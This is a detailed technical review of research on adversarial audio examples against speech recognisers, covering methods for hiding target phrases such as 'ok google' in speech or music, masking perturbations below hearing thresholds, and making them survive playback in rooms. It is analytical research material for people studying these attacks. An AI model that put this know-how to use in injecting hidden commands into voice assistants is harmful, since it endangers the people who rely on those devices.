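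A margin loss needs to know which symbol belongs in each frame. The CTC loss does not, because it sums over all alignments. Trying every alignment of a sentence would take far too long, so Carlini and Wagner took one from the first stage. They ran the CTC attack to get a working example x₀, read off the most likely symbol in each frame, and fixed this sequence as the alignment π. Starting from δ = x₀ − x, they then solved

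minimise |δ|² + Σ_i c_i × ℓ(f(x + δ)_i, π_i)
such that dB_x(δ) < τ

where f(x + δ)_i is the network's output for frame i. Each frame has its own weight c_i because some characters are harder to produce than others. A single weight would have to be large enough for the hardest character, and would then be larger than necessary everywhere else. The paper does not explain how they set the individual weights.

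The second stage guarantees the target phrase only with a greedy decoder. A greedy decoder picks the highest-scoring symbol in each frame, and when every frame's margin loss is zero, that symbol is the wanted one. A beam search adds up the probabilities of many alignments, and the margin loss does not measure that total.

Suppose an attacker wants the two-frame recording to be transcribed as silence. The blank is already the most probable symbol in both frames, so the margin loss is zero, yet a beam search returns "a". The CTC loss for silence is still well above zero, so the first-stage attack would keep changing the audio.

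Later work kept this restriction. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) notes that DeepSpeech typically uses a beam search of width 500, but follows Carlini and Wagner in using greedy decoding instead.

### Results on Common Voice

The main experiment used the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers. For each clip, Carlini and Wagner picked ten incorrect transcripts at random, excluding any that would need more than 50 characters per second of audio, which gave 1,000 pairs of clip and target. They note that accepting less than an exact match would have allowed much quieter perturbations.

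The first stage succeeded on every pair, at a mean relative loudness of −31 dB. At that level, the perturbation's peak is 2.8% of the recording's. The second stage lowered the mean to −38 dB, or 1.3%. This 2.2-fold improvement is somewhat smaller than the threefold difference between the best and worst losses in Carlini and Wagner's work on images.

The distortion varies widely around the average. The preprint gives a "95% confidence interval" of −15 dB to −45 dB for the first stage. This range must describe the individual examples, because a confidence interval for the mean of 1,000 results with that spread would be only about one decibel wide if the results were independent. At −45 dB the perturbation peaks at 0.6% of the recording's level, and at −15 dB it peaks at 18%. The 100% success rate therefore includes some examples with fairly loud perturbations.

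Carlini and Wagner call the perturbation "nearly inaudible" but report no listening test. They instead invited readers to listen, and their web page has samples with perturbations 50, 35 and 20 dB below the original audio. Houdini's listening test had gaps, but it did measure whether people could tell the difference.

Longer target phrases needed louder perturbations, with each extra character adding about 0.1 dB. Forty more characters would add about 4 dB, which makes the perturbation's peak 1.6 times as high. Longer source recordings made the attack easier, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, although Carlini and Wagner could not show this with statistical significance.

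Generating one example took about an hour on a single Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card of the time. Processing ten at once reduced this to a few minutes each, but every example then needed some individual fine-tuning. The 1,000 pairs would take about six weeks one at a time, or about four days in batches of ten, excluding the fine-tuning. An attacker preparing a file in advance could wait an hour, but the method as published was far too slow to alter live speech.

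### Dense text, music and silence

The attack also worked on more extreme tasks, with loudness varying widely between them. The percentages in this table are converted from the decibel figures.

| Task | Mean relative loudness | Perturbation's peak as a share of the recording's |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Speech to a chosen phrase, second stage, greedy decoder | −38 dB | 1.3% |
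| Text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Music to a chosen phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB (no mean given) | under 0.6% |

At 50 characters a second, every frame has to hold a character of the target. Only one alignment is possible, so the attacker can skip the first stage and start with the margin loss.

In the talk, Carlini and Wagner showed how much text a short clip can hold. DeepSpeech transcribed the original clip as "most of them were staring quietly at the big table", which is 50 characters long. It transcribed the altered clip as the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, from "It was the best of times" to "the epoch of incredulity". That passage has 164 characters without punctuation. The double "o" and double "s" in "foolishness" each need a blank between the repeated letters, so the passage takes at least 166 frames, or 3.3 seconds.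 A person speaking at the average rate that Amodei and colleagues measured would need 11 to 12 seconds to say it.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked five-second clips of classical music without speech, using phrases from Common Voice as targets. These attacks needed louder perturbations than those on speech and 20,000 iterations, four times the limit for speech. DeepSpeech transcribes an altered four-second clip from Bach's first cello suite, available on their web page, as "speech can be embedded in music". It finds no words in the original clip.

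Silence was the easiest target. An attacker can simply use the empty phrase as t, but Carlini and Wagner got slightly better results by also accepting a string of spaces. The loss then only has to make either the blank or the space beat every other symbol in each frame:

ℓ(x) = Σ_i max( max_{s′∉{blank, space}} f(x)_{i,s′} − max_{s∈{blank, space}} f(x)_{i,s}, 0 )

The paper prints this formula with the sign reversed as well. Suppose a frame gives the letter "e" a probability of 0.5, the blank 0.3 and the space 0.1. The corrected loss is 0.2, and gradient descent reduces it by lowering the probability of the "e" or raising that of the blank or the space. The printed version gives a loss of zero for the same frame, so gradient descent would leave the "e" in place.

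Carlini and Wagner use this result to explain part of the advantage of longer recordings. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attacker can silence those he does not need and keep a sequence that already resembles the target. In a short recording, he has to create characters that are not in the original. The same reasoning fits the greater difficulty of starting from music, for which the recogniser outputs no characters to keep.

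### Why a single gradient step fails

The fast gradient sign method, one way to apply Houdini, takes a single step. Applied to the raw samples with a chosen phrase t, it gives

x′ = x − ε × sign(∇ CTC-loss(x, t))

This can work on an image because a neural network is often close to linear near a given input, so thousands of tiny changes that each push the output the same way add up to a large change. If speech recognisers behaved the same way, an attacker would need one gradient calculation rather than thousands.

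Carlini and Wagner tested this by plotting the CTC loss along two straight lines from the same recording. The first leads to an adversarial example their iterative attack had found. The second follows the fast gradient sign direction for the same distance, up to about 3,000 on the plot's scale of L2 distortion (the square root of the sum of squared changes).

Close to the original recording, the loss falls faster in the fast gradient sign direction than along the line to the known example. It soon flattens out in the gradient sign direction, but along the line to the known example it eventually drops below 10, where the transcript matches the target. A nearby solution therefore exists, but the gradient at the starting point does not lead to it. The iterative attack finds it by computing a new gradient after every small move.

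The single step could still make a transcript wrong, which is all an untargeted attack requires, but iterative methods did this with less distortion.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure to the nonlinear MFCC calculation and the many successive steps of the LSTM. They take the plot as preliminary evidence that adversarial examples for audio differ from those for images. Their earlier results make the contrast less sharp, because a single-step targeted attack also did poorly on a large image classifier. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the single-step fast gradient sign method reached the target label in 42% of average-case attacks on handwritten digits, but in only 2% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. An iterative version succeeded in 99% on ImageNet.

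*Beyond $L_p$ clipping* (2021) reports that the Carlini and Wagner attack fell short of 100% success on Wav2Letter, a recogniser with neither recurrent layers nor MFCCs. The paper suggests that the missing recurrence or the missing MFCCs made the attack less successful. This also complicates the explanation, because if these parts mainly made a network harder to attack, Wav2Letter should be the easier target. But a single gradient step and a long optimisation can fail for different reasons, and Wav2Letter differs from DeepSpeech in other ways too. The attack's 100% success rate was measured on DeepSpeech and may not hold for other recognisers.

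### Noise, compression and playback

Adding a little random noise to each sample of the examples from the main experiment destroyed the target transcript, even when the noise was too weak to change how DeepSpeech transcribed ordinary speech. The examples were this fragile because the attack keeps lowering the cap until it can no longer find a solution, so the final example has very little margin.

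An attacker can recover some of that margin by making the perturbation louder. Carlini and Wagner aimed for a more confident transcription and used Expectation over Transforms, which optimises the average result over many random distortions instead of the result for a single file. The examples then survived random noise at −30 dB, but the perturbation became about 10 dB louder, which roughly triples its peak. That increase would raise the first-stage mean to about −21 dB.

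MP3 compression needed a different approach because an MP3 encoder rounds and discards information, which leaves no useful gradient. In each iteration, Carlini and Wagner's released code compresses the current audio to MP3, decodes it and runs the result through the recogniser. It then computes the gradient for the decoded audio and applies it to the uncompressed samples as if compression had changed nothing, a technique called a straight-through estimator. Any single step may be wrong, but the errors average out enough over many iterations for the attack to work.

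Making the adversarial examples survive MP3 compression raised the distortion by about 15 dB, which makes its peak 5.6 times as high. Added to the mean of −31 dB, this gives about −16 dB, close to the loudest of the original examples. The paper does not report how many clips were used for either variant or how often the attacks succeeded, so these increases are rough indications.

Carlini and Wagner's examples no longer produced the target phrase when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone, so an attacker had to deliver the digital file directly to the recogniser. Carlini and Wagner conclude that the examples "present a limited real-world threat". They left open whether better examples could survive playback, whether a single perturbation could work on any recording, and whether an example made for one recogniser would fool another.

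## Making the perturbation quieter to the ear and faster to compute

A loud sound hides weaker sounds that are close to it in frequency or that come shortly before or after it. This effect, called masking, makes the peak of a perturbation a poor guide to what people hear. Carlini and Wagner's cap on the peak does not account for masking. An attacker who knows what the speech masks can add more energy where the speech will hide it and much less elsewhere.

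The idea of using masking to hide the perturbation comes from *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018), which used the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to attack Kaldi, a hybrid recogniser that combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) then applied masking to an end-to-end recurrent recogniser.

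### Calculating what the speech hides

Qin and colleagues model only masking between frequencies. They cut the recording into windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, starting a new one every 512 samples. For each window they calculate a masking threshold, the level below which a listener should not notice sound added at a given frequency.

A Fourier transform first gives the power at each frequency. The playback volume of a digital file isn't fixed, so Qin and colleagues shift the speech's levels to put its strongest component at 96 dB, and shift the perturbation's levels by the same amount.

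The next step picks out the maskers, the components that hide others. A masker has to be a local peak in the spectrum and the strongest component within half a Bark. (The Bark scale divides the range from 20 Hz to 16 kHz into 24 bands that reflect how the ear separates frequencies.) It also has to exceed the threshold in quiet, the faintest level a person can hear when there is no other sound. With f in kilohertz, the paper approximates this threshold in decibels as

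ATH(f) = 3.64 f^(−0.8) − 6.5 e^(−0.6 (f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 f⁴

which gives 23 dB at 100 Hz and −5 dB at 3.3 kHz, where hearing is most sensitive.

Each masker raises the threshold around it. At the masker's own frequency, b on the Bark scale, the new threshold is 6.025 + 0.275b decibels below the masker's level. It drops by 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies. Towards higher frequencies it drops more slowly if the masker is louder than 40 dB, by 27 dB per Bark less 0.37 dB for every decibel above 40. For a masker at 1 kHz, these rules give the following thresholds:

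| Level of the masker | One Bark below (about 850 Hz) | At 1 kHz | One Bark above (about 1,165 Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 dB | 25 dB | 52 dB | 32 dB |
| 80 dB | 45 dB | 72 dB | 59 dB |

In quiet, a person could hear a tone of 3 or 4 dB at any of the three frequencies. A 30 dB tone at 1,165 Hz is therefore easy to hear by itself, but the model predicts that it is inaudible next to a 60 dB tone at 1 kHz.

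The combined threshold θ_x(k) at frequency k is the sum of the powers of the individual thresholds and the threshold in quiet, so two maskers that each allow 40 dB at some frequency together allow 43 dB. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone, which is cautious because noise-like sounds mask more strongly.

The penalty then charges the perturbation only for energy above this threshold:

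ℓ_θ(x, δ) = the average over k of max( p_δ(k) − θ_x(k), 0 )

where p_δ(k) is the perturbation's level in decibels. If the threshold is 40 dB, a perturbation at 38 dB costs nothing and one at 45 dB costs 5. The sum of squares in the 2018 attack would charge for both.

The logarithms in this formula can make the gradients unstable, so Qin and colleagues removed them and compared powers directly. Without the logarithms, exceeding a 40 dB threshold by 5 dB adds a hundred times as much to the penalty as exceeding a 20 dB threshold by 5 dB, although a listener might notice either. The penalty is therefore weakest at the frequencies and moments where the speech masks the perturbation least.

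In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Szurley and Kolter (2019) attacked DeepSpeech using a different penalty. It counts all of the perturbation's energy, but gives it less weight where the masking threshold is higher. A threshold 20 dB higher reduces the weight about sixteenfold. They attacked 100 LibriSpeech clips with the target "open the door" and succeeded on all of them, with or without the penalty.

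With the penalty, the SNR fell from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, which means about 2.4 times as much noise power, but the estimated sound quality rose from 3.3 to 4.0 on a scale that ends at 4.5. Szurley and Kolter estimated quality with PESQ, a program designed to assess telephone networks and codecs, rather than with human listeners, so their result does not measure what people hear. When they gave the penalty much more weight, the attack began to fail.

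### The two-stage attack on Lingvo

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a Google recogniser based on Listen, Attend and Spell. Its encoder has convolutional and LSTM layers, and an LSTM decoder writes the text. Because Lingvo does not use CTC, the attack lowers the cross-entropy instead, which is low when the decoder gives a high probability to each successive symbol of the target. The complete loss is

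ℓ = ℓ_net + α × ℓ_θ

where ℓ_net is the cross-entropy and α is the weight of the masking penalty.

Minimising both terms from the start was difficult, because it is hard to push a large perturbation below the threshold while still fooling the network. The attack therefore has two stages. The first sets α to zero and largely follows the 2018 method. It runs for 1,000 iterations and initially caps the perturbation at 2,000 sample units.

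The second stage removes the cap and introduces the masking penalty with α = 0.05. Every 20 iterations, the attack multiplies α by 1.2 if the transcript still matches the target. Every 50 iterations, it multiplies α by 0.8 if the transcript does not match, which gives the network loss more influence. This stage runs for 4,000 iterations. With no cap, the perturbation may peak higher than before, as long as the speech masks it.

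The experiment used 1,000 LibriSpeech clips, each with a target sentence of about the same length as the original. The attack made Lingvo output the exact target for every clip, whereas Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without a mistake. Matching the lengths made the task easier, and Qin and colleagues considered it unrealistic to fit a much longer sentence into a short clip.

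The same method can run on DeepSpeech. A notebook from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, applies it to a PyTorch version of the recogniser and changes "the university" to "the universal" and "again again" to "gain gain". These targets are so close to the originals that the notebook is a demonstration of the code and gives little evidence of the attack's strength.

### Listening tests

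Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed control questions. Each person wore headphones, answered one type of question about 20 clips or pairs of clips, and could replay the audio as often as they liked. The clips came from 100 of the 1,000 attacks. For comparison, Qin and colleagues also ran the Carlini and Wagner attack with the same targets.

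| Question | What people heard | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any background noise? | Original | 19% yes |
| | Carlini and Wagner attack | 66% yes |
| | Masked attack | 23% yes |
| Which clip sounds more natural? | Original and Carlini and Wagner attack | 82% chose the original |
| | Masked attack and Carlini and Wagner attack | 83% chose the masked attack |
| | Original and masked attack | 66% chose the original |
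| Are these clips identical? | The same clip twice | 85% yes |
| | Original and Carlini and Wagner attack | 24% yes |
| | Original and masked attack | 76% yes |

Masking clearly helped. The results also provide the listening test that Carlini and Wagner's 2018 paper lacked, although for an attack on a different recogniser. Two-thirds of the answers reported noise in the kind of perturbation that the 2018 paper had called "nearly inaudible".

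The evidence that people cannot hear the masked perturbations at all is weaker. Qin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the 19% and the 23%, but the sample was small. The 77 remaining people gave at most 1,540 answers, or about 170 for each row of the table if the study divided them evenly. If those answers were independent, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 percentage points fewer reports of noise to 13 points more.

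When people could compare the masked clip directly with the original, they chose the original 66% of the time. If listeners guessed whenever they heard no difference, they heard a difference in about a third of the pairs. The same calculation gives about two-thirds for the Carlini and Wagner attack. The effect was smaller when listeners were asked whether the clips were identical, perhaps because those who were unsure could answer "identical" instead of having to choose one.

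Schönherr and colleagues tested whether people could understand the hidden command by asking 22 listeners to transcribe original and attacked clips through headphones in a soundproofed chamber. The average word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the attacked clips, and nobody picked out the hidden command. The listeners also recognised no speech when they heard the perturbation alone. None of them were native English speakers, which may have made subtle words harder to catch.

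In a second test, 27 listeners rated the sound quality of speech, music and birdsong. They rated attacked clips significantly higher when the attack used hearing thresholds, but usually rated the originals higher still. As with Qin and colleagues' pairs, direct comparison made the perturbation easier to notice. The victim of a real attack would rarely have the original for comparison.

Tests like these can show whether people notice a perturbation under particular listening conditions. Wearing headphones, hearing replays and being asked about noise make a perturbation easier to notice than it would be for someone half-listening to a television across the room. Qin and colleagues' listeners also improved with practice, by about 3% in the second half of the session. But the online participants used their own equipment in uncontrolled surroundings, so poor headphones or a noisy room may have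 hidden some perturbations.

When Qin and colleagues repeated the study with much noisier attacks, listeners reported noise in the original clips only 6% of the time, down from 19%. They suggest that hearing obviously noisy clips made the clean ones easier to recognise. Percentages from separate listening studies may therefore not be comparable, even if the question is the same.

### Making the attack work in simulated rooms

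The noisier attacks were designed to work when played through a loudspeaker in a room. Qin and colleagues simulated the room's echoes from its dimensions, its reverberation time and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. The simulator produces an impulse response, the pattern of echoes that a single click would make in that room, and convolves it with the recording to add the echoes to every sample.

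The attack optimises the average result over many such rooms. It first searches for a perturbation that works in one randomly chosen room at a time, lowering the cap after each success. It then raises the cap by 300 or 400 sample units and searches for one that works in ten random rooms at once. Qin and colleagues generated 1,000 rooms for this training and tested 100 clips in another 100 rooms from the same distribution.

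| Clips played in the simulated test rooms | Exact transcripts | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 31.37% | 15.42% |
| Room attack, cap raised by 300 | 62.96% | 14.45% |
| Room attack, cap raised by 400 | 64.64% | 13.83% |
| Room attack with masking | 49.65% | 22.98% |

The reference transcript contains the speaker's words for the original clips and the attacker's target for the others. Neither the Carlini and Wagner attack nor the masked attack without room training ever succeeded in these rooms.

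The version in the bottom row starts from the attack with the cap raised by 300 and adds the masking penalty. It uses the masking threshold of the original recording, without echoes. A room filters the speech and the perturbation in the same way, so a perturbation below the threshold should stay roughly below it after playback, as long as most of the echo's energy arrives within one 128-millisecond window.

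Masking could not be added to 19% of the examples without making them unreliable across the training rooms. The paper does not make clear whether the 49.65% success rate includes these failures. If it covers only the other 81%, the rate for all the examples would be about 40%.

The room-attack perturbations were much easier to hear. Listeners reported noise in 100% of the clips without masking and 83% of those with it. They could tell the original from the masked version 89% of the time. The paper's title describes the examples as both imperceptible and robust, but the experiments achieved these properties separately and showed robustness only in simulation.

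Qin and colleagues report no test with a real loudspeaker. They say only that their examples "do not play fully over-the-air" and leave the problem to future work. Their simulator models the echoes of a room but not background noise or the distortions of a loudspeaker and microphone. Szurley and Kolter used real equipment, as did *Imperio* (2019), an attack on Kaldi.

### Weighted sampling on DeepSpeech

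Masking adds computing time to an attack that is already slow. The basic masked attack runs 5,000 iterations for each clip, and the masked version designed for playback in rooms runs 16,000. In *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2019) aimed to reduce the time needed to compute attacks on DeepSpeech.

They found that more than 55% of the time went on correcting the last three wrong characters of the transcript, and 32% on the last one alone. By then, most of the recording already produces the right text, so their method concentrates on the parts that don't. It compares the current transcript with the target, finds the frames that belong to the wrong characters, traces these back to intervals in the audio and multiplies the perturbation there by 1.2.

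Carlini and Wagner's second stage also gave different weights to different characters, but it could start only from an adversarial example that already worked. Liu and colleagues' weighting can begin earlier, and it follows the transcript as it changes instead of fixing one alignment. Once the attack has succeeded, their method multiplies the step size by 0.8 every 50 iterations, which helps it find a quieter solution without overshooting.

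The "sampling" in the title means that the attack changes only some of the audio samples (75% in the main experiment). The paper gives no rule for choosing which ones. It argues that changing only some frames can be enough to make the target the most probable phrase. That argument applies only if the unchanged samples come in long stretches, because each frame covers several hundred samples.

Liu and colleagues also added a term to the loss that penalises abrupt jumps between neighbouring samples, to remove harsh clicks. They tested the complete attack on the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, the same selection rule Carlini and Wagner used.

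| | Carlini and Wagner | Weighted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Time per example | about 3,600 seconds | 251 seconds |
| Mean relative loudness | −38 dB | −46.92 dB |
| Success rate | 100% | 100% |

The new attack was about 14 times as fast as the 2018 attack, and its perturbations peaked at roughly a third of the level. The improvement in loudness may be larger still, because Liu and colleagues used beam search, for which the 2018 result was −31 dB.

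Most of the gain in speed comes from running at most 500 iterations instead of 5,000, and Carlini and Wagner had already cut their time to a few minutes per example by processing ten at once. The paper does not time the weighting, the sampling and the shrinking steps separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The smoothing term accounts for only a small part of the lower peak. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with three other measures of distortion, the mean relative loudness was still between −44.5 and −45 dB. They say the smoother version sounds better and provide samples, but they report no listening test. Their attack does not use a masking threshold, so a lower peak does not guarantee that people would hear less noise.

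They also added random noise, up to a set limit, to every audio sample and tested whether the examples still worked. The table gives the share that still produced the target phrase at each limit. For a recording that peaks at 10,000, noise of up to 30 units has a relative loudness of about −50 dB.

| Attack | Noise up to 5 | Noise up to 15 | Noise up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 23% | 4% | 1% |
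| 75% of samples changed | 42% | 18% | 6% |
| 30% of samples changed | 58% | 21% | 11% |
| 5% of samples changed | 71% | 40% | 27% |
| Expectation over Transforms, trained on noise up to 30 | 74% | 29% | 4% |
| 75% of samples changed, with the same training | 85% | 30% | 9% |

Changing fewer samples made the examples more robust to noise. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the unchanged samples, which keep the audio closer to the original. But they report, without giving figures, that changing too few samples lowers the SNR and the success rate. A lower SNR means a stronger perturbation, which could itself explain part of the robustness.

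## Attacks played through a loudspeaker

Carlini and Wagner's attack always worked when the altered file went straight into DeepSpeech, but it failed when a loudspeaker played the file to a microphone. Voice assistants get their input from a microphone, so an attack from across a room works only if the perturbation survives playback. Qin and colleagues achieved this only in simulated rooms.

### What a room does to a perturbation

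On its way to the recogniser, the sound passes through a loudspeaker, the air in the room and a microphone. The recogniser receives

r = h ∗ (x + δ) + w

where w is noise, h is the impulse response from loudspeaker to microphone, and ∗ is convolution, which turns each sample into a weighted sum of itself and earlier samples:

(h ∗ x)_i = Σ_k h_k x_{i−k}

The weights h_k capture the echoes. They also capture how the loudspeaker and microphone strengthen some frequencies and weaken others.

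A single echo can greatly change a perturbation. If the reflected sound travels one metre farther than the direct sound, it arrives about 2.9 milliseconds later. A tone of 1,715 Hz completes five cycles in that time, so the echo reinforces it. If the reflected path is ten centimetres longer still, the delay becomes five and a half cycles and the echo partly cancels the tone. This change lowers the tone's level by 9.5 dB if the echo has half the amplitude of the direct sound, but by only 1.7 dB if it has a tenth.

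In *Metamorph*, Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020) measured these effects before designing an attack on DeepSpeech. To separate the devices' effects from the room's, they placed a high-quality loudspeaker half a metre from four phones in an anechoic chamber, where the walls absorb sound instead of reflecting it. The phones had similar frequency responses up to 8 kHz, but between 2 and 4 kHz the response varied by 6 dB on an iPhone 8 and by 3 dB on a Samsung S7. Even without echoes, this variation was enough to cause wrong characters in every transcript of Carlini and Wagner's examples.

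Chen and colleagues then measured the acoustic responses of an office, a corridor and an apartment. At half a metre, the direct sound was much stronger than the reflections, and the three places had similar responses. At 8 metres, which they could test only in the office and the corridor, the reflections were relatively stronger and the responses differed widely. Carlini and Wagner's examples never worked at that distance. DeepSpeech gave the same transcript when Chen and colleagues only scaled the audio up or down, so the drop in volume did not cause the failures.

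Weak background noise did less harm to the attacks. When Chen and colleagues mixed recorded voices, music or engine noise into the attacked files, the transcripts still contained nearly all the target's characters if the files were more than 26 dB above the noise. With voices in the background, the share of correct characters fell quickly as that margin shrank from 26 to 22 dB.

Playback also changes where the recogniser's frames begin, because a microphone may start recording at any moment. In a digital attack, the attacker knows exactly which samples fall into each frame, and the perturbation can become tuned to that alignment. To prevent this, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, put a random length of silence before the audio in each optimisation step, a technique they took from earlier work.

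### Optimising over many rooms at once

An attacker who knew the impulse response h could include it in the optimisation and aim for the target transcript after playback. But measuring h would usually require control of the victim's device. Attackers therefore commonly use Expectation over Transformation, which averages the loss over many possible rooms.

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, applied this to DeepSpeech. In the notation used here, they solved

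minimise E_{h,w} [ CTC-loss( h ∗ (x + B(δ)) + w, t ) + ε‖δ‖ ]

where E is the average over impulse responses h and random noise w, B is a filter that limits the perturbation to a band of frequencies, and ε sets the penalty for a loud perturbation. A change that exploits the echoes of one room may raise the loss in others, so the average favours changes that help in most of them. A low average doesn't guarantee success in every room.

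Computing the average over every room at each step takes a lot of computation, so Yakura and Sakuma used a random sample from 615 recorded impulse responses, taken from public collections made for research on removing echoes from speech. Chen and colleagues used 370 recorded responses. Others simulate the rooms, which gives an unlimited supply of responses but leaves out whatever the simulator doesn't model. Ettenhofer and colleagues worried that a perturbation might overfit to a fixed collection, so they had a neural network generate eight new responses at every step.

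Researchers still use this method against recognisers other than DeepSpeech. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which uses perturbations to protect speakers' privacy from commercial recognisers, averages the loss over recorded room impulse responses and random noise. It also uses 615 responses, though from a different set of collections.

### Three phrases at half a metre

Yakura and Sakuma limited the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. They chose this exact band by experiment, because it was distorted less. They also argued that loudspeakers and microphones cut off sounds outside the range of human hearing, about 20 to 20,000 Hz, but this can't explain the 4,000 Hz limit, because audio with 16,000 samples a second contains nothing above 8,000 Hz.

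Yakura and Sakuma made their examples from four seconds of Bach's first cello suite and four seconds of "To the Sky" by Owl City, which has singing. The target phrases were "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google". A small JBL loudspeaker played the examples in a meeting room, about half a metre from a microphone. In a separate test, they broadcast the examples by FM to a portable radio in the same room and recorded the radio's sound. They played each example ten times and counted a success only when the transcript matched the target exactly.

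Each of the six combinations of music and phrase had an example that worked on every play, both through the loudspeaker and by radio. The table gives the SNR of these examples and of quieter ones that worked at least half the time.

| Music and target | SNR at 100% success | Perturbation's power as a share of the music's | SNR of the quieter example | Its success, loudspeaker / radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
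| Bach, "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 12% | 11.9 dB | 60% / 50% |
| Bach, "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 30% | 6.6 dB | 60% / 60% |
| Bach, "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 95% | 4.2 dB | 80% / 70% |
| Owl City, "hello world" | 11.8 dB | 7% | 12.2 dB | 70% / 50% |
| Owl City, "open the door" | 13.4 dB | 5% | 14.6 dB | 90% / 100% |
| Owl City, "ok google" | 2.6 dB | 55% | 8.7 dB | 90% / 70% |

These perturbations are strong. The one that turned Bach into "ok google" had almost as much power as the music. Accepting a lower success rate allowed perturbations that were 4 to 6 dB weaker for "ok google" and 0.4 to 2.6 dB weaker for the other phrases.

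The song needed less noise than the cello for every phrase. Yakura and Sakuma attribute this to the singing, which already contains sounds that can help form the target phrase. In their text they report the larger SNR for Bach's cello piece, but this contradicts both their tables and their explanation.

They also tested the attack with parts of the method removed, keeping "hello world" as the target. Without the room responses, the attack still worked if it used both the frequency band and the random noise, but the SNR fell to −4.2 dB for Bach and −3.8 dB for Owl City, meaning the perturbation was more than twice as powerful as the music. Using the room responses cut the required perturbation power by a factor of about 22 for Bach and 36 for Owl City. Every other reduced version of the attack failed.

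The 100% success rate may be too high because of how the examples were selected. For each combination, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate examples from the optimisation ten times each, which took more than 18 hours. They then reported the quietest example that had succeeded every time. An example that works 90% of the time has a 12% chance of passing ten plays by loudspeaker and ten by radio, so some of the selected examples may have passed by chance. They do not report testing the selected examples again. Chen and colleagues later listed the attack's success rate at half a metre as 80%, without explaining the figure.

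Six combinations of music and phrase are enough to show that the attack is possible, but too few to show how often it would work on other phrases. Carlini and Wagner's 100% success rate came from 1,000 pairs of recordings and targets. Even among the three phrases tested here, the noise required for the same music varied by 9 to 11 dB, and the shortest phrase was the hardest. Yakura and Sakuma acknowledge that three phrases seem too few to judge the attack's efficiency, and say they tested so few because physical playback takes time. They also tested only one meeting room and one distance.

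In the listening test, 25 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk heard each of the six examples that had always worked. Between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal, depending on the example. One listener compared the sound to "a bad Skype connection", and another thought there were birds in the background. Nobody identified the target phrase, even after learning that the clip contained a voice.

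When listeners then saw a list of eight possible phrases, most said they couldn't make anything out. The published percentages imply that 46 of the 150 answers named a phrase and six of those were right, about what guessing would produce, so the command was well hidden. Yakura and Sakuma call the examples "almost unnoticeable", but 44% of all answers reported something abnormal. The original clips weren't tested, so it is unclear how many listeners would have said the same about unaltered music.

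### Metamorph: reaching across an office

Chen and colleagues started with a similar attack, averaging the CTC loss over their 370 impulse responses. It always worked within a metre, but its success rate fell to about 60% at 2 metres and to zero beyond that. The recogniser still transcribed many of the target characters at longer distances, so the perturbation was partly effective but too closely adapted to the rooms used to create it.

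Their solution was to train a second network, called a domain discriminator, to recognise which of 21 environments an altered recording had passed through. The environments differed in room, distance and equipment. The attack then adjusts the perturbation to make this network fail, which should remove features that work only in particular places. The combined loss is

ℓ = ℓ_ctc + γ × ℓ_stable − β × ℓ_room

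where ℓ_ctc is the average CTC loss and ℓ_room is the discriminator's loss. The minus sign means that the attack succeeds better when the discriminator does worse. The term ℓ_stable penalises perturbations whose output changes when a little noise is added to the audio. Chen and colleagues introduced it after finding that the probability of some target characters could fall from 0.9 before playback to 0.1 afterwards.

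Each recorded impulse response already combines the effects of the device and the room, so the attack's optimisation accounts for them together, although the devices and rooms had been measured separately.

Another version is designed to make the perturbation less noticeable. It shapes the noise to resemble a harmless sound such as music or birdsong and removes very small changes, so that the perturbation covers less of the recording.

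The main experiment used nine music clips and eleven speech clips, each with its own target. Chen and colleagues played every example 100 times at each of 29 locations in an office building. Phones recorded the sound, and DeepSpeech transcribed the recordings afterwards. With a clear path between loudspeaker and phone, the share of transcripts that exactly matched the target was as follows.

| Distance | Basic attack | With the discriminator | Less noticeable version |
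|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 m | about 60% | 100% | over 90% |
| 3 m | 0% | 100% | over 90% |
| 5 m | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 8 m | 0% | 50% | 5% |

The version with the discriminator still succeeded 90% of the time at 6 metres, much farther than Yakura and Sakuma's half metre. None of the 370 impulse responses came from the test building, so an attacker doesn't need to measure the victim's room in advance. But the evidence comes from a single building, and success there still depended on position.

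Chen and colleagues report an average success rate of 85.5% when a wall or a wooden partition blocked the direct path between loudspeaker and microphone. Their conference poster, *Poster: Room-Scale Over-the-Air Audio Adversarial Examples* (2020), shows that this average covers only 11 of the 20 blocked locations. In one corner of the office, fewer than half of the characters were transcribed correctly. The less noticeable version of the attack never produced the full phrase at 11 of the 20 locations, and its best result was 25%.

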